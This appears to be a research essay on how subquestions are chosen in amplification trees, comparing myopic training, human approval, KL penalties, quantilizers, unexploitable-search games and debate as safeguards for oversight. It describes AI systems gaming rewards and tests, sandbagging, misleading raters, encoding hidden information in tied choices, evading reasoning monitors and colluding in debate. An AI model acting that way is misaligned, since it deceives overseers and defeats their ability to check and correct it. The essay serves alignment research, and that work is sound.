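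Much of the disagreement is about whether an overseer can judge a step without forecasting its consequences. People often do this by relying on habits and rules. Hugh can approve a question about past failures because good engineers ask it, even if he can't predict the answer. Imitation relies even less on forecasts, so the training of H′, which only imitated an expert's questions, was already myopic in this sense.

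The objection is a convincing reason not to treat one-step training as a guarantee of safety, but it is less convincing as a claim that one-step training is as dangerous as ordinary training. Ordinary training rewards any exploit that works, including one nobody could have imagined. One-step training relies on the overseer's forecasts, so it can reward an exploit only if the overseer has imagined it. This advantage shrinks as the forecasts get more accurate.

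### What a single step can still do

One-step training doesn't prevent exploits that work immediately. If a rare question makes the overseer give it the top rating, the selector will learn to ask it under either kind of training. The same is true of questions that only sound thorough. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognized each test and returned the expected output. MONA did not discourage this trick, so Farquhar and colleagues relied on a penalty for long programs. They argue that tricks within a single step are usually easier to detect, because the model has fewer ways to mislead its overseer.

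That argument depends on the size of a step. Kimi's orchestrator can start many subagents in one stage, so an overseer who rated whole stages would have to judge all their questions together. A selector could then spread a misleading line of inquiry across those questions, even if it received no reward from later stages. Farquhar and colleagues recommend choosing the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, which for a branch selector might be one subquestion.

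A selector might also plan ahead even though its training never rewarded planning. Critics and defenders of myopic training largely agree that it doesn't necessarily produce myopic thinking. To predict which questions a far-sighted overseer will approve, a selector may need to work out what they will lead to, and it could use the same skill for a goal of its own. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe an agent that thinks about its goals and deliberately commits its future selves to them. The training wouldn't encourage this, but it might select for agents that do it.

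Such a selector could act on its preference whenever several questions have the same rating. If five of the 16 candidates tie for the top rating at each of seven levels, it can choose any of them without losing reward. By always picking the one it prefers, it could make a particular path up to 5⁷, or 78,125, times as likely as it would be if ties were broken at random. Finer ratings would leave fewer ties, provided the distinctions reflect real differences in quality. *Unexploitable search*, a proposal from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, addresses this freedom with randomness instead of myopic rewards.

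### First questions that pay off late

The main drawback of one-step training is that it can miss good questions whose value isn't obvious. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder. An overseer who agreed with them would have rated it low, so a system trained with MONA would probably never have learned it.

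Decomposition is especially vulnerable to this, because a first question is often useful only for making a better second question possible. Suppose Hugh usually starts by asking about loads, and is right about 70% of bridges. If he started by asking about past failures, he would be right about 80%. The best approach, which is right 95% of the time, is to ask which mill made the steel, then where else that mill's steel was used, and then whether any of it cracked. But Hugh would never think of the later questions, and if he asked about the mill and then continued in his usual way, he would be right only 60% of the time.

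If Hugh rates each first question by how well he would do after it, the selector learns to ask about past failures, which works better than copying him, which would give 70%. Farquhar and colleagues prove that when the approval is an expert's true expected reward from each point on, a selector that maximizes the one-step objective does at least as well as the expert. But Hugh's selector will never ask about the mill, a question that ordinary training might discover after enough runs. One-step training would also find the best policy if Hugh's approval were perfect, but he would already have to know the value of every question.

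Hugh's ratings don't all need to be accurate, as long as the best question is rated highest. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves a similar condition for step rewards added up over a run. Maximizing these totals is guaranteed to preserve the best final outcome only if they never rank a worse action as high as the best ones. For a myopic selector, each question's own rating has to meet that standard.

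An overseer is most likely to manage this on familiar kinds of problems, where experience has shown which first steps tend to be useful. It also helps that judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one. The selector could attach an explanation to the question about the mill, and Hugh might then see its value and rate it above the one about past failures. The explanation gives the selector another way to mislead him, but only within the current step. One commenter on the blog post suggested having raters mark down any leap in reasoning they can't follow, even a correct one.

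Amplification can also help, because an overseer with many copies of the model can think about a question for much longer than the selector did. The overseer can correct some mistakes too. If Hugh approves a useless question, he sees its answer before rating the next one, and usually wastes only part of the budget. But if he never recognizes why a question matters, he can't correct his low rating of it.

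A designer can compromise by counting rewards for a few steps instead of one. In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons tended to make the agent more capable and more likely to cheat, and agents with poor approval needed a longer horizon to do the task well. A horizon of three levels would let the selector discover the question about the mill without Hugh's help, if finding the cracked steel earned a reward at the third level. It would also give the selector a reason to set up any exploit that takes three levels or fewer. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could safely have a longer horizon, but a designer usually won't know how many steps the shortest exploit takes.

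## Letting humans approve each choice

One-step training is only as good as the approval it relies on. In 2014, Christiano had already described an agent that bases every decision on approval. The agent, Arthur, estimates how highly a human, Hugh, would rate each available action if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating, even if it expects better results from another. If Arthur plays chess this way, it makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not win.

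Arthur acts only on ideas that look good to both him and Hugh, so his performance is limited by the weaker of the two. Christiano accepted this limitation in exchange for mistakes that he expected to do less harm. If Hugh is bored and rates carelessly, Arthur does careless work, and Hugh will probably notice, whereas a system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error.

### Approval inside the agent

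Arthur also makes choices while it predicts Hugh's ratings, such as which calculation to run next. If it picks whichever calculation helps the prediction most, it still has a goal. Christiano proposed that approval should govern these choices too, so that Arthur runs a calculation because Hugh would rate that decision highly. For a branch selector, approval would then govern both which subquestion it chooses and how it makes the choice.

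He thought such an agent would not exploit errors in the ratings. Suppose Hugh overrates any question that contains the word "comprehensive". A selector that maximizes his rating might try thousands of wordings and discover this. But Hugh would give a very low rating to a plan to search for wordings that fool him, so a selector that needs his approval for its methods would not carry it out.

This could lead to an endless regress, because working out whether Hugh would approve of a step takes further steps, each of which would also need approval. Christiano avoids the regress by leaving low-level steps to fixed instructions and simple heuristics. For example, a program moves a number from one register to another because that is its next instruction. The programmer chose that instruction because it tends to produce behavior Hugh approves of. The program doesn't check each instruction for Hugh's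 approval, just as a goal-directed program doesn't check each instruction against its goal.

One of Christiano's examples is almost a small branch selector. He had written a function that chose between two methods for the next step of an optimization, using a heuristic that performed poorly. He could instead have labeled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his labels. The model could then choose between the methods and prompt him for more labels when needed.

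A commenter could not see how internal approval would avoid Hugh's errors instead of moving them down a level. Hugh might, for example, approve the method "prefer questions like the ones earlier reviewers praised", which sounds sensible but leads back to "comprehensive". Internal approval would still help if Hugh judged methods more reliably than questions, and he might, since there are fewer methods and he can spend longer on each. The bigger difficulty is that nobody reviews a neural network's internal steps. A defender of internal approval conceded in the same discussion that it is not really relevant to AI built by scaling up known training methods. Such training rewards a selector for high ratings however it gets them, so Christiano's argument about exploiting errors does not apply to it.

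### Whether the hard problem has only moved

About a year later, Christiano raised a broader objection to his own proposal. Someone still has to define what Hugh would approve of on reflection and build a system that reliably optimizes for it. Those problems may be as serious as those a goal-directed agent faces. If so, approval-direction merely hides them in the definition of approval or in the agent's internal organization.

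He replied that the remaining problems are different and mostly easier. People need to know only what the agent knows to judge an action, whereas they might have to become far wiser than anyone is now to judge a whole future. If an agent must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond, the overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to hold it, with at least as much evidence as the agent and at least as much time to think.

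For internal organization, Christiano argued that a flawed component would have to cause irreversible trouble during a single action, which he found implausible in most cases. His best counterexample was an outsider who threatens the part of the agent that manages its memory until it forgets a crucial fact.

That reply is convincing when actions are small. But in an amplification tree, a single answer at the top can require thousands of subquestions, and the branch selector chooses them all before Hugh sees a result, so a bad early choice can affect many later ones. Christiano preferred to give each component its own standard of approval, rather than have every component do whatever raises the rating of the whole. A selector trained on the final score optimizes for that overall rating from the start. Christiano warned that even a system with separate standards may end up doing so if the standards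 are too crude.

In 2026, a researcher who has always doubted that IDA would work well argued that approval-direction was worth keeping even without IDA. The argument starts from Demski's observation that an agent that maximizes a person's future evaluation benefits from manipulating that person. But if the person as they are now evaluates each plan, a plan to brainwash them scores badly, because they don't want to be brainwashed.

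The researcher sees the same pattern in human pride. Someone who admires an honest friend will usually not trick that friend into believing they are honest too, even if the trick is sure to work, because they imagine the friend disapproving as soon as the idea occurs to them. Imagining an evaluator can therefore lead a mind to reject plans to deceive the real one, although stronger motives sometimes override this.

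The researcher presented this as a case worth studying and had no plan for building it. No person could inspect the billions of plans an AI would consider, so the AI would need a learned substitute for the person, and the substitute's judgments could differ from the person's. The person also might not understand the AI's ideas well enough to rate them. A commenter added that if imagined approval drifts from what is good, there may be no feedback to correct it. The same difficulties arise whenever a designer tries to put Hugh in charge of a selector.

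### Copying, rating, forbidding and penalizing

A designer can bring Hugh's judgment into the choice of subquestions in at least four ways:

| Method | How far the selector can move from Hugh's own questions | What the tree loses |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the questions Hugh asks | Not at all, if the copy is exact | Questions Hugh would not think of |
| Let Hugh rate proposed questions | Up to 4 bits per choice with 16 random candidates, and no fixed limit for a trained selector | Questions whose value Hugh cannot see |
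| Give written rules | No limit among the questions that the rules allow | Whole subjects |
| Penalize departures from how Hugh would continue | A limit set by the size of the penalty | Unusual questions, including good ones |

Copying is the safest by this measure, but it preserves Hugh's blind spots, such as the weld.

Rating lets the selector propose a question about the weld, which Hugh may recognize as good even though he wouldn't have thought of it. But he has to use the rating scale carefully. In Christiano's example, Arthur is about to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. If Hugh knows whether it will collapse, and always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for driving across, so he does.

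A selector would skip the question about welds for the same reason if only one bridge in 100 had a cracked weld. The ratings have to reflect how serious each mistake is. If Hugh deducts 1 point for an unnecessary question and 500 for a missed crack, the selector loses about 1 point on average by asking and 5 by skipping.

Comparing proposals side by side can also help. In the discussion of *Unexploitable search*, a commenter considered an AI that gives sound advice about experiments but never mentions what the researchers have overlooked. If the researchers saw that advice next to a version that mentions the oversight, they would prefer the second version as long as they could recognize the problem. Some problems might be too subtle for them to recognize even after the best possible explanation.

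Rules differ from ratings because Hugh sets them before any question arrives. The graduate student who studied adversarial questions in HCH proposed a rulebook for the person the model imitates. It would ban unrestricted searches and might also require that person to reply "unable to safely answer" to political questions and to questions about decision theory, where the student expected credible threats. The student thought that broad enough rules could exclude a dangerous area without listing what is in it, so the rulebook's author would not have to foresee every danger.

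This approach gives up a lot. When a commenter asked whether it meant giving up on AI help with moral and social progress, the student said yes, at least until a later system could take on politics. Rules also do little to restrain a search among the questions they permit. If the rules allow 80% of the questions Hugh normally asks, following them takes only 0.3 bits of selection, but a selector can still pick the one permitted question in a billion that misleads him.

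Another commenter pointed out that a model may meet stronger reasons to break a rule than any it saw in training, and that some models would then break it. The rules also don't change the person's motives, so someone who believes that only a forbidden message can save the world will look for a permitted way to convey it.

### A penalty for leaving the human's path

The remaining method appears in a comment on *Unexploitable search*. At any point in the model's work, a person may take over and continue as effectively and safely as they can. A second model learns to imitate these continuations, and training penalizes the main model for KL divergence from this second model. The commenter expected this to discourage actions that look very strange to humans, which probably include many exploits. He preferred human continuations to those of a base model (a language model without further training)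 because a base model might be scheming or much less capable than people.

For a branch selector, the objective would be

E[r(Q)] − β · KL(η ‖ µ)

where r(Q) is the score of question Q, η and µ are the selector's and Hugh's distributions over questions at that point in the tree, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A standard result gives the distribution that maximizes this:

η(Q) = µ(Q) · exp(r(Q)/β) / Z

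Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If scores run from 0 to 1, Z is at least 1, so no question becomes more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under µ. With β = 0.25, the limit is about 55 times, or 5.8 bits. For a path of seven choices in a row, the limit is about 40 bits if each choice has its own score, but stays at 5.8 bits if a single score from 0 to 1 covers the whole path.

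This limit holds for any score, even a badly chosen one, but only if training finds the best policy. The penalty applies to an average, so a selector with a worse policy could still occasionally ask a harmful question and receive only a small penalty.

One of the researchers behind *Unexploitable search* replied that human continuations become a bottleneck once the AI is more capable than people, and that the method needs fresh continuations throughout training. The researcher did not want to assume that sufficiently capable people or a steady supply of continuations would be available for AI that does AI research. With cheap access to such people, the researcher could imagine preferring the penalty, depending on how many demonstrations the method needs and how quickly it trains away bad behavior that was present at the start.

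Amplification is a partial answer, because Hugh could write the continuations with help from many copies of the current model. That would improve the human path, but µ would then depend on a tree that already contains a selector.

### Learning to please a rater

A selector trained on ratings has more freedom than one trained to copy, and models have a record of using such freedom to please the rater. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on human ratings could make language models better at convincing people that their answers were right without making the answers more accurate.

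A later experiment compared ratings with imitation. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*, one team trained a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible but wrong answers on purpose. Another team tried to recover its real ability using only weaker models as supervisors. Training on a supervisor's ratings alone almost always failed because the model learned to write convincing wrong answers. On olympiad mathematics, nearly all of these runs produced no real improvement.

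Imitating the answers of GPT-4o-mini recovered 85% to 94% of full performance. With the much weaker Llama 3.1-8B as supervisor, imitation recovered only 40% on mathematics. Imitating first and using ratings afterward was the most reliable method, recovering 88% to 99% even with the weaker supervisor. The researchers think imitation breaks the model's tendency to answer wrongly, so it starts giving some correct answers that the ratings can reinforce.

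This is encouraging for a designer who first trains a selector on Hugh's own questions and later lets him rate its proposals. But the model could already solve the problems and had only learned to hide that ability. Imitating Hugh would help less if the selector had to discover better questions than his. Training on ratings alone might also work better with a model that did not start out giving wrong answers on purpose.

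Developers of current models have run into the same problem in ordinary training. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) reports that in February 2026, during reinforcement learning, Anthropic's Mythos Preview began writing comments to a "reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer. It had also learned to exploit a reward meant for honesty by piling up warnings and qualifications. Anthropic went back to a version of the model saved three days earlier and changed the training tasks. If Hugh rewarded candor in the same way, a selector might learn to add doubts to every subquestion.

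*Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes a version of Claude that Anthropic deliberately trained on the worst of its exploitable tasks. The model cheated on other tasks that had a grader. On requests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, such as helping with a terrorist plot, it behaved no worse than the regular model. But when Anthropic told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible, it did things it had otherwise refused to do. If this result carries over to choosing questions, a selector that has learned to cheat could keep cheating under frequent approval, because rating every choice means that it always has a visible grader.

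### Approving the stated reasons

Hugh might ask the selector to explain each choice before he approves it. If his ratings depended on these explanations, training would shape the explanations as well as the questions. If the selector asked about the grade of steel, Hugh would give it a low rating for saying "because the answer will sound confident" and a high rating for saying "because the steel carries the load." Training would then teach the selector to give the second explanation for the same question.

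Google tries to avoid this. Its safety report states that the company avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning or using their output as a training signal. *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi's review of a new Google model, quotes the report. Hugh could follow the same policy by rating the question without seeing the explanation, while a colleague reads the explanation and stops the run if it reveals a problem. But without the explanation, Hugh may rate a question like the one about the steel mill too low.

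Keeping explanations out of the ratings may not keep them honest either. If the designers discard every selector whose reasons alarm the colleague, they will end up with one that gives unalarming reasons, even if those reasons are false. The blogger suggests that indirect pressure may be one reason models' reasoning is getting harder to monitor. The review adds that Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat such monitoring when it has a motive to, though it then does worse on hard tasks.

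Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that reward can favor self-serving reasoning even when the reward is not based directly on the reasoning. Baum considers an agent that is rewarded for completing a task and penalized when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Breaking the rule increases the agent's expected reward whenever the gain exceeds the expected penalty.

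Suppose, with invented figures, that the selector gains 10 points by leaving out the weld question and that Hugh notices one time in five. With a penalty of 40 points, the selector loses 8 points on average, so it still gains from the omission. Raising the penalty to 60 increases the average loss to 12 and removes the incentive. But if further training makes the omission half as noticeable, the average loss falls to 6 and the incentive returns. This is why Baum thinks that more training can make a system less safe and that a better monitor doesn't solve the underlying problem. The argument is about incentives and does not establish how quickly real selectors learn to avoid notice.

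### The work of reviewing a tree

Even a human who judges questions perfectly has limited time to review them. Suppose each node in Hugh's seven-level tree asks three subquestions, and the selector draws 16 fresh candidates for each. The tree then contains 3 + 9 + … + 2,187 = 3,279 questions, chosen from 52,464 candidates. At 30 seconds per question, Christiano's estimate of how fast people could test random questions, Hugh would need about 27 hours to review the chosen questions and 437 hours, or 11 working weeks, to review all the candidates.

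An important bridge might justify 27 hours of review. But training on 10,000 such trees would involve about 33 million chosen questions, and one person would need 164 years to review them at 30 seconds each. Ten people could review about 6% of them in a year. Thirty seconds is also a low estimate by Christiano's standard, which is that an overseer should think for at least as long as the selector and with as much evidence. To judge a question six levels down, Hugh may first have to read the chain of questions that led to it.

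IDA makes human review much more manageable because each training example covers only one level of decomposition. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, tens of thousands of examples were enough for a model to learn how the expert split questions. If 30,000 examples had three subquestions each, reviewing them all at 30 seconds per subquestion would take 750 hours. Those experiments used toy problems and a hand-coded expert, so real questions could need far more examples, but having humans review the training data is not absurd. Review gets harder once a trained selector keeps changing its questions, because old ratings cover fewer and fewer of the new ones.

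Anthropic's experience shows how review can fall behind. Xataka reports that in spring 2026 the company was creating training tasks faster than its tools could check them, and alerts piled up waiting for human attention. In April, Anthropic froze changes to these tasks for about a month and rebuilt much of its review process. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. Some reviewers had dismissed real problems as false alarms.

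Unlimited review would have its own danger, because the more candidates Hugh reviews, the more chances the selector has to find one he misjudges. One commenter on Christiano's proposal imagined a computer powerful enough to simulate Hugh in a box and show him a description of every possible sequence of actions and a dial for his approval. The sequence with the highest approval would be one whose description brainwashes him. Someone replied that a search over single actions would find only single actions that win his approval, and that Hugh should ideally be smarter than the process that generates them, which is the purpose of amplification. The same person accepted that a long enough search will find actions Hugh misjudges, even if the generator is simple.

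The usual way to save labor is to train a model on Hugh's ratings and let it approve the rest. This replaces his judgment with a proxy score that the selector can query any number of times. Suppose the approval model judges 9,999 of every 10,000 questions correctly but gives the top score to the other one, which is bad. If the selector asked random questions, the average tree would contain 0.33 of these bad questions. If it instead picks the highest-scoring of 16 candidates each time, it encounters about five per tree and asks nearly all of them, because nothing else scores higher. A trained selector could learn to write such questions and ask many more.

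If Hugh checked 100 of that tree's 3,279 questions at random, he would have only about a 15% chance of seeing any of the five. He would do better to start with the highest-scoring questions, where the approval model's overestimates are concentrated, and to retrain the model on the mistakes he finds. The selector would then adapt to the corrected model, and he would have to check again.

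## Choosing branches at random or letting an opponent choose

Choosing branches at random would end the contest between Hugh and a selector that adapts to his corrections, because a random choice doesn't depend on any score. Alternatively, a designer could let an opponent choose and reward it for exposing errors.

### What random choice costs

If Hugh draws each subquestion at random from the base distribution, the choice adds no selection pressure. A question that comes up once in a billion draws stays that rare, even if someone designs a bad score.

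This uses up most of his budget. Even if 1,000 paths in his seven-level tree lead to the cracked weld, a sample of 10,000 random paths has less than a 4% chance of including one.

Random choice also can't correct a biased list. If a trained model proposes 16 subquestions and 15 of them are about steel, a random draw has a 15 in 16 chance of picking one about steel. So the protection depends on who or what proposes the subquestions.

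### Quantilizers

A quantilizer combines random choice with some optimization. It ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected score, then picks at random from the top fraction q. If the base distribution reflects what people would do, the result is a compromise between imitating a person and maximizing the score. Jessica Taylor developed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it.

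The limit on harm takes one line to derive. Let µ(a) be the base probability of question a, η(a) the quantilizer's probability of asking it, and c(a) the harm it does, which is never negative. The quantilizer drops the questions outside the top fraction and divides the probabilities of the rest by q so that they add up to 1. No question can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before, and

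E_η[c] = Σ η(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ µ(a)·c(a) = E_µ[c]/q

However bad the score is, picking from the top tenth multiplies the expected harm by at most 10, and picking from the top hundredth by at most 100. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better on the score. For example, a random question from the top sixteenth averages the 97th percentile of the score, while the best of 16 random questions, which has the same limit, averages the 94th.

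*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to rewards that are sometimes false. Suppose one question in 1,000 is worthless but gets a perfect score. A selector that maximizes the score might ask only those questions. The paper's agent instead picks at random from all questions that score above 1 − √0.001, or about 0.97. If scores range evenly from 0 to 1, about 3.2% of questions qualify, and at most one in 32 of those is worthless. The agent's average reward is then within about 0.06 of the maximum.

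These limits help only if the base distribution does little harm. *when to use quantilization* explains that this can be a reasonable assumption because a teacher may forget to penalize some failures, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. The assumption fails for Hugh's bridge, so a quantilizer protects him much less from his own omissions than from strange questions. If he forgets the weld in 95% of his reviews, the limit for a quantilizer that uses the top sixteenth is 16 × 95%, which is more than 100% and so rules nothing out.

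They also do badly in repeated games, according to MIRI. In a tree, the factor of 1/q can apply again at every level, so seven choices from the top sixteenth can multiply the harm by 16⁷, as with best-of-16 selection. One way to avoid this is to quantilize over complete paths. Hugh could draw many seven-question lines of inquiry as he would normally pursue them, score each as a whole, and pick at random from the top sixteenth. The harm from the whole path is then multiplied by at most 16. But the selector can only find a good line of inquiry among ordinary ones, not build an exceptional one by improving each question in turn.

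### A hidden aim among equally good questions

Randomness is also useful when several questions are equally good. *Unexploitable search*, by Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving, is about tasks with many correct solutions. A misaligned AI could do harm through its choice among these solutions, even if it always gives a correct one. For example, it might write code that works but will be easier to attack later. Pfau and Irving call this the exploitable search problem.

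The AI could use its freedom in choosing questions to pursue a secret goal or pass on information. Suppose it asks 3,279 questions in Hugh's tree, choosing each freely from five with the same rating. Those choices can carry about 7,600 bits, or roughly 950 characters of hidden text, without reducing its reward. Pfau and Irving expect that an AI whose choices can't carry much information would also struggle to pursue a secret goal through them.

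The obvious remedy is to reward variety during training. In theory, the best policy under such a reward picks evenly among equally good solutions, so a hidden aim can't influence the choice. But training will rarely find that policy, and an AI can increase variety in ways that don't matter. For example, an AI writing code could rename variables at random, and a selector could ask the same question about steel in a hundred different wordings.

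Computer scientists sometimes force a random choice with a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed number of bits. The designer picks a random hash function and accepts only solutions that hash to all zeros. With 20 bits, the AI has to try about a million solutions to find one that passes. But hundreds of lines of code allow so many choices of spacing, comments and names that blocking them all might take thousands of bits, and no efficient method could then find a solution that passes.

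Pfau and Irving propose a game between two AI players instead:

1. Bob secretly chooses a rule that labels some outputs "evil".
2. Alice, who can't see the rule, produces an output.
3. If the rule accepts her output, Alice wins.
4. If the rule labels it evil, Bob wins only if he can produce an output that scores about as well and that the rule accepts.

Bob can make a rule about anything. Suppose eight first questions are equally good, and one of them serves Alice's hidden aim. Bob does best with a rule that accepts only one of the eight, picked at random. If Alice always asks her favorite, Bob learns to exclude it and wins every time. If she picks at random, she wins one time in eight, and neither player can gain by changing strategy while the other keeps theirs.

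This equilibrium makes Alice's choice random but doesn't ensure that it is good. Pfau and Irving therefore add the symmetric-solutions assumption that every bad output has a good one near it with a similar score. This would hold if every bad program were a good one with a small, removable flaw. Under this assumption, at least half of Alice's outputs would be good.

Unlimited players would reach the same result as an ideal reward for variety, so any advantage of the game must be practical. Bob's rules could be short written prompts, such as one requiring the answer to draw on a particular paper. No short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables, so the game would encourage differences that people can describe instead of that kind of variety.

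A commenter objected that the game could corrupt a harmless AI. If Bob can write a rule that accepts only good outputs, he can also write one that accepts only evil ones. An Alice who was always nice would then lose, so she would learn to be evil about half the time. One of the researchers behind the proposal replied that most short prompts have nothing to do with safety, and that if nearly all high-scoring outputs are good, an Alice who is always nice is already close to the equilibrium. The researcher conceded that keeping the total probability of evil outputs low would require a very strong assumption, which probably fails for hidden flaws in code.

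The game is more promising as a defense against harm that requires many choices to work together. If Alice's plan needs a particular kind of question at all seven levels, and she asks it half the time at each, she completes the plan in one run out of 128 on average. If a single question can cause the harm, asking it half the time is almost as bad as always asking it.

*Unexploitable search* reports no experiments, but one of the researchers described a test that would be convincing. A model would first learn to write vulnerable code by imitation, then be trained on the game. The method would pass if the model's rate of vulnerabilities returned to normal after a number of steps proportional to the number of bad examples it had imitated.

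### Spot checks

Hugh can also let the selector choose the questions and use randomness only to decide which answers to check. The selector can't predict which ones he will pick, so it can't learn to put its mistakes elsewhere. How well this works depends mostly on how many mistakes there are. For a tree with 10,000 answers at the bottom:

| Wrong answers | Chance that 20 random checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
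|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 2% | about 2,600 |
| 100 | 18% | about 300 |
| 1,000 | 88% | about 30 |

Spot checks are therefore good at catching careless work but rarely catch a single decisive error. A penalty could deter such an error, but with 20 checks, it would have to exceed 5,000 points to deter an error that gains the selector 10. Spot checks also can't reveal that a question was never asked.

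### An opponent who knows where to look

Checking takes far less work if someone who knows where the error is decides what to check. Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*, is based on this idea. Two AI agents play a zero-sum game in which they take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things.

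Suppose Alice misstates the number of primes below 2³⁰ (about a billion). She also has to say how many are in the lower half of that range. Her count for at least one half must then be wrong, and Bob picks a half that is wrong. Alice splits that half, and they continue until a single number is left. This takes 30 choices, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime. If Alice miscounted only one number, 30 random choices would lead to it about once in a billion debates.

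If Bob is a strong opponent, he will have picked the branch where Alice was weakest, so the judge can learn something about the whole tree from one path. If Bob's best objection fails, the others would probably have failed too.

Irving and colleagues also suggest bringing this into amplification. The model that writes subquestions normally imitates a person, but they would train it to expose inconsistencies in the answers, making it an optimized branch selector. They see this as an advantage because a human would no longer have to be able to think of the right question. Such a selector might generate a question about the weld even if Hugh would never ask one.

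Their only experiment tested this kind of selection on handwritten digits. The judge was a small model that had to recognize a digit from four or six of its pixels. Two agents who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, but neither could lie about a pixel. The table shows how often the judge was right:

| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Rivals choose | Rivals choose, and the liar must name its digit first |
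|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Evidence chosen by two opponents was better than random evidence, and much better when the liar couldn't change its story. The setting favored honesty in one respect, because one agent was assigned to tell the truth. Both agents could try out moves on the judge, which they couldn't do to the same extent with a person.

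Debate needs opponents of about equal strength, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. Using copies of one model for both roles solves this, but copies may share goals and cooperate, as the two models in adversarial IDA might. Irving and colleagues warn against rewarding both agents for honesty, which would make cooperation easier. Nobody has a definition of honesty to base the reward on, so the agents could agree on a consistent set of lies.

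Training could also cycle between honesty and lying. Once both agents are honest, they may lose the ability to point out lies because they never need to use it. One of them can then go back to lying and win for a while.

### Errors that nobody can find

Bob's choice of branch is better than a random one only if he knows roughly where the error is. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with people arguing about physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could often argue in a way that kept the opponent from knowing this. They call such arguments obfuscated.

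Suppose Hugh's bridge has 10,000 rivets and will fall if any one of them fails. Alice claims that every rivet is sound. Bob knows from the bridge's sag that one has failed, but neither of them can tell which. Whichever branch he picks will almost certainly lead to a sound rivet, and he will lose. Now suppose all the rivets are sound, Alice is honest, and Bob is lying about the sag. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument, an opponent who insists that it contains a mistake somewhere, and a rivet that turns out to be sound.

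In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for building such arguments. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, then asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but nobody knows which. The debater defends each in the same way, which gives four statements, one of them false, then eight, and so on. After ten rounds, an opponent who picks branches at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false one.

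An earlier improvement to the rules for choosing branches required a debater who wanted to pursue a branch to give up a small part of their score. If both debaters were willing to do so, chance decided who chose. This stopped dishonest debaters from stalling by repeatedly returning to the same question, but it didn't help anyone find an obfuscated error.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may be able to trust an argument only if random checks would find any flaw in it. This is true of arguments that are short, or that stay correct unless many of their steps are wrong. They believe that many important decisions can't be supported by such an argument.

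One commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano's team had considered this, but an expert's reason for suspicion may be hard to explain to a judge. For example, a physicist may just feel that one way of setting up a problem will get messy.

The problem also affects amplification. In a reply on the same page, one of the researchers described the equivalent in IDA as a decomposition that includes questions the model can't answer. It isn't always possible to distinguish such a decomposition from a good one without expanding the entire tree. A branch selector that favors a particular answer could therefore split the question so that neither people nor the selector itself could detect the error.

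### Asking the opponent for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. She gains if Bob's later estimates, or the human judge at the end, support her, and loses if they don't.

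Alice, who makes the claim, now chooses the branch, and Bob no longer has to find the error. If one rivet in 10,000 has failed, he can give each a 0.01% chance of being the bad one. To gain much, Alice has to point to a rivet for which this estimate is badly wrong, and she can't find it either. She therefore gains almost nothing from her argument, and Bob can say that the bridge is probably unsafe.

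But Bob can give the same estimates when every rivet is sound, and an honest Alice will then do badly too. The protocol therefore guarantees success only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim can change the conclusion with a probability of at most ρ·ε. If the bridge needs all 10,000 rivets, ρ is 10,000. If it stands as long as three quarters of them hold, a quarter must fail together to bring it down, and ρ is only about 4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get the same figure for the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective, when two thirds of them do.

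They prove that, in a tree of depth d, an honest prover who has a stable way to split the question and can answer all the subclaims earns an expected reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. They also prove that, against a prover who often lies, some estimator not vastly more complex than the prover keeps the average reward below that level. If no stable split exists, the protocol rejects the argument even when it is true. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem caused by defining stability in terms of conditional probabilities.

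For stable arguments, the gain over random choice can be large. If Bob picked branches at random in Hugh's tree, he would need about 16⁷, or 268 million, debates to catch one hidden flaw. With ρ = 4, the new protocol gives a useful training signal after about 4⁷, or 16,384. But the estimator's size in the proof grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about 280 trillion for 16. These are upper limits, and a trained model might do far better, but they suggest that Hugh should split questions into only a few parts.

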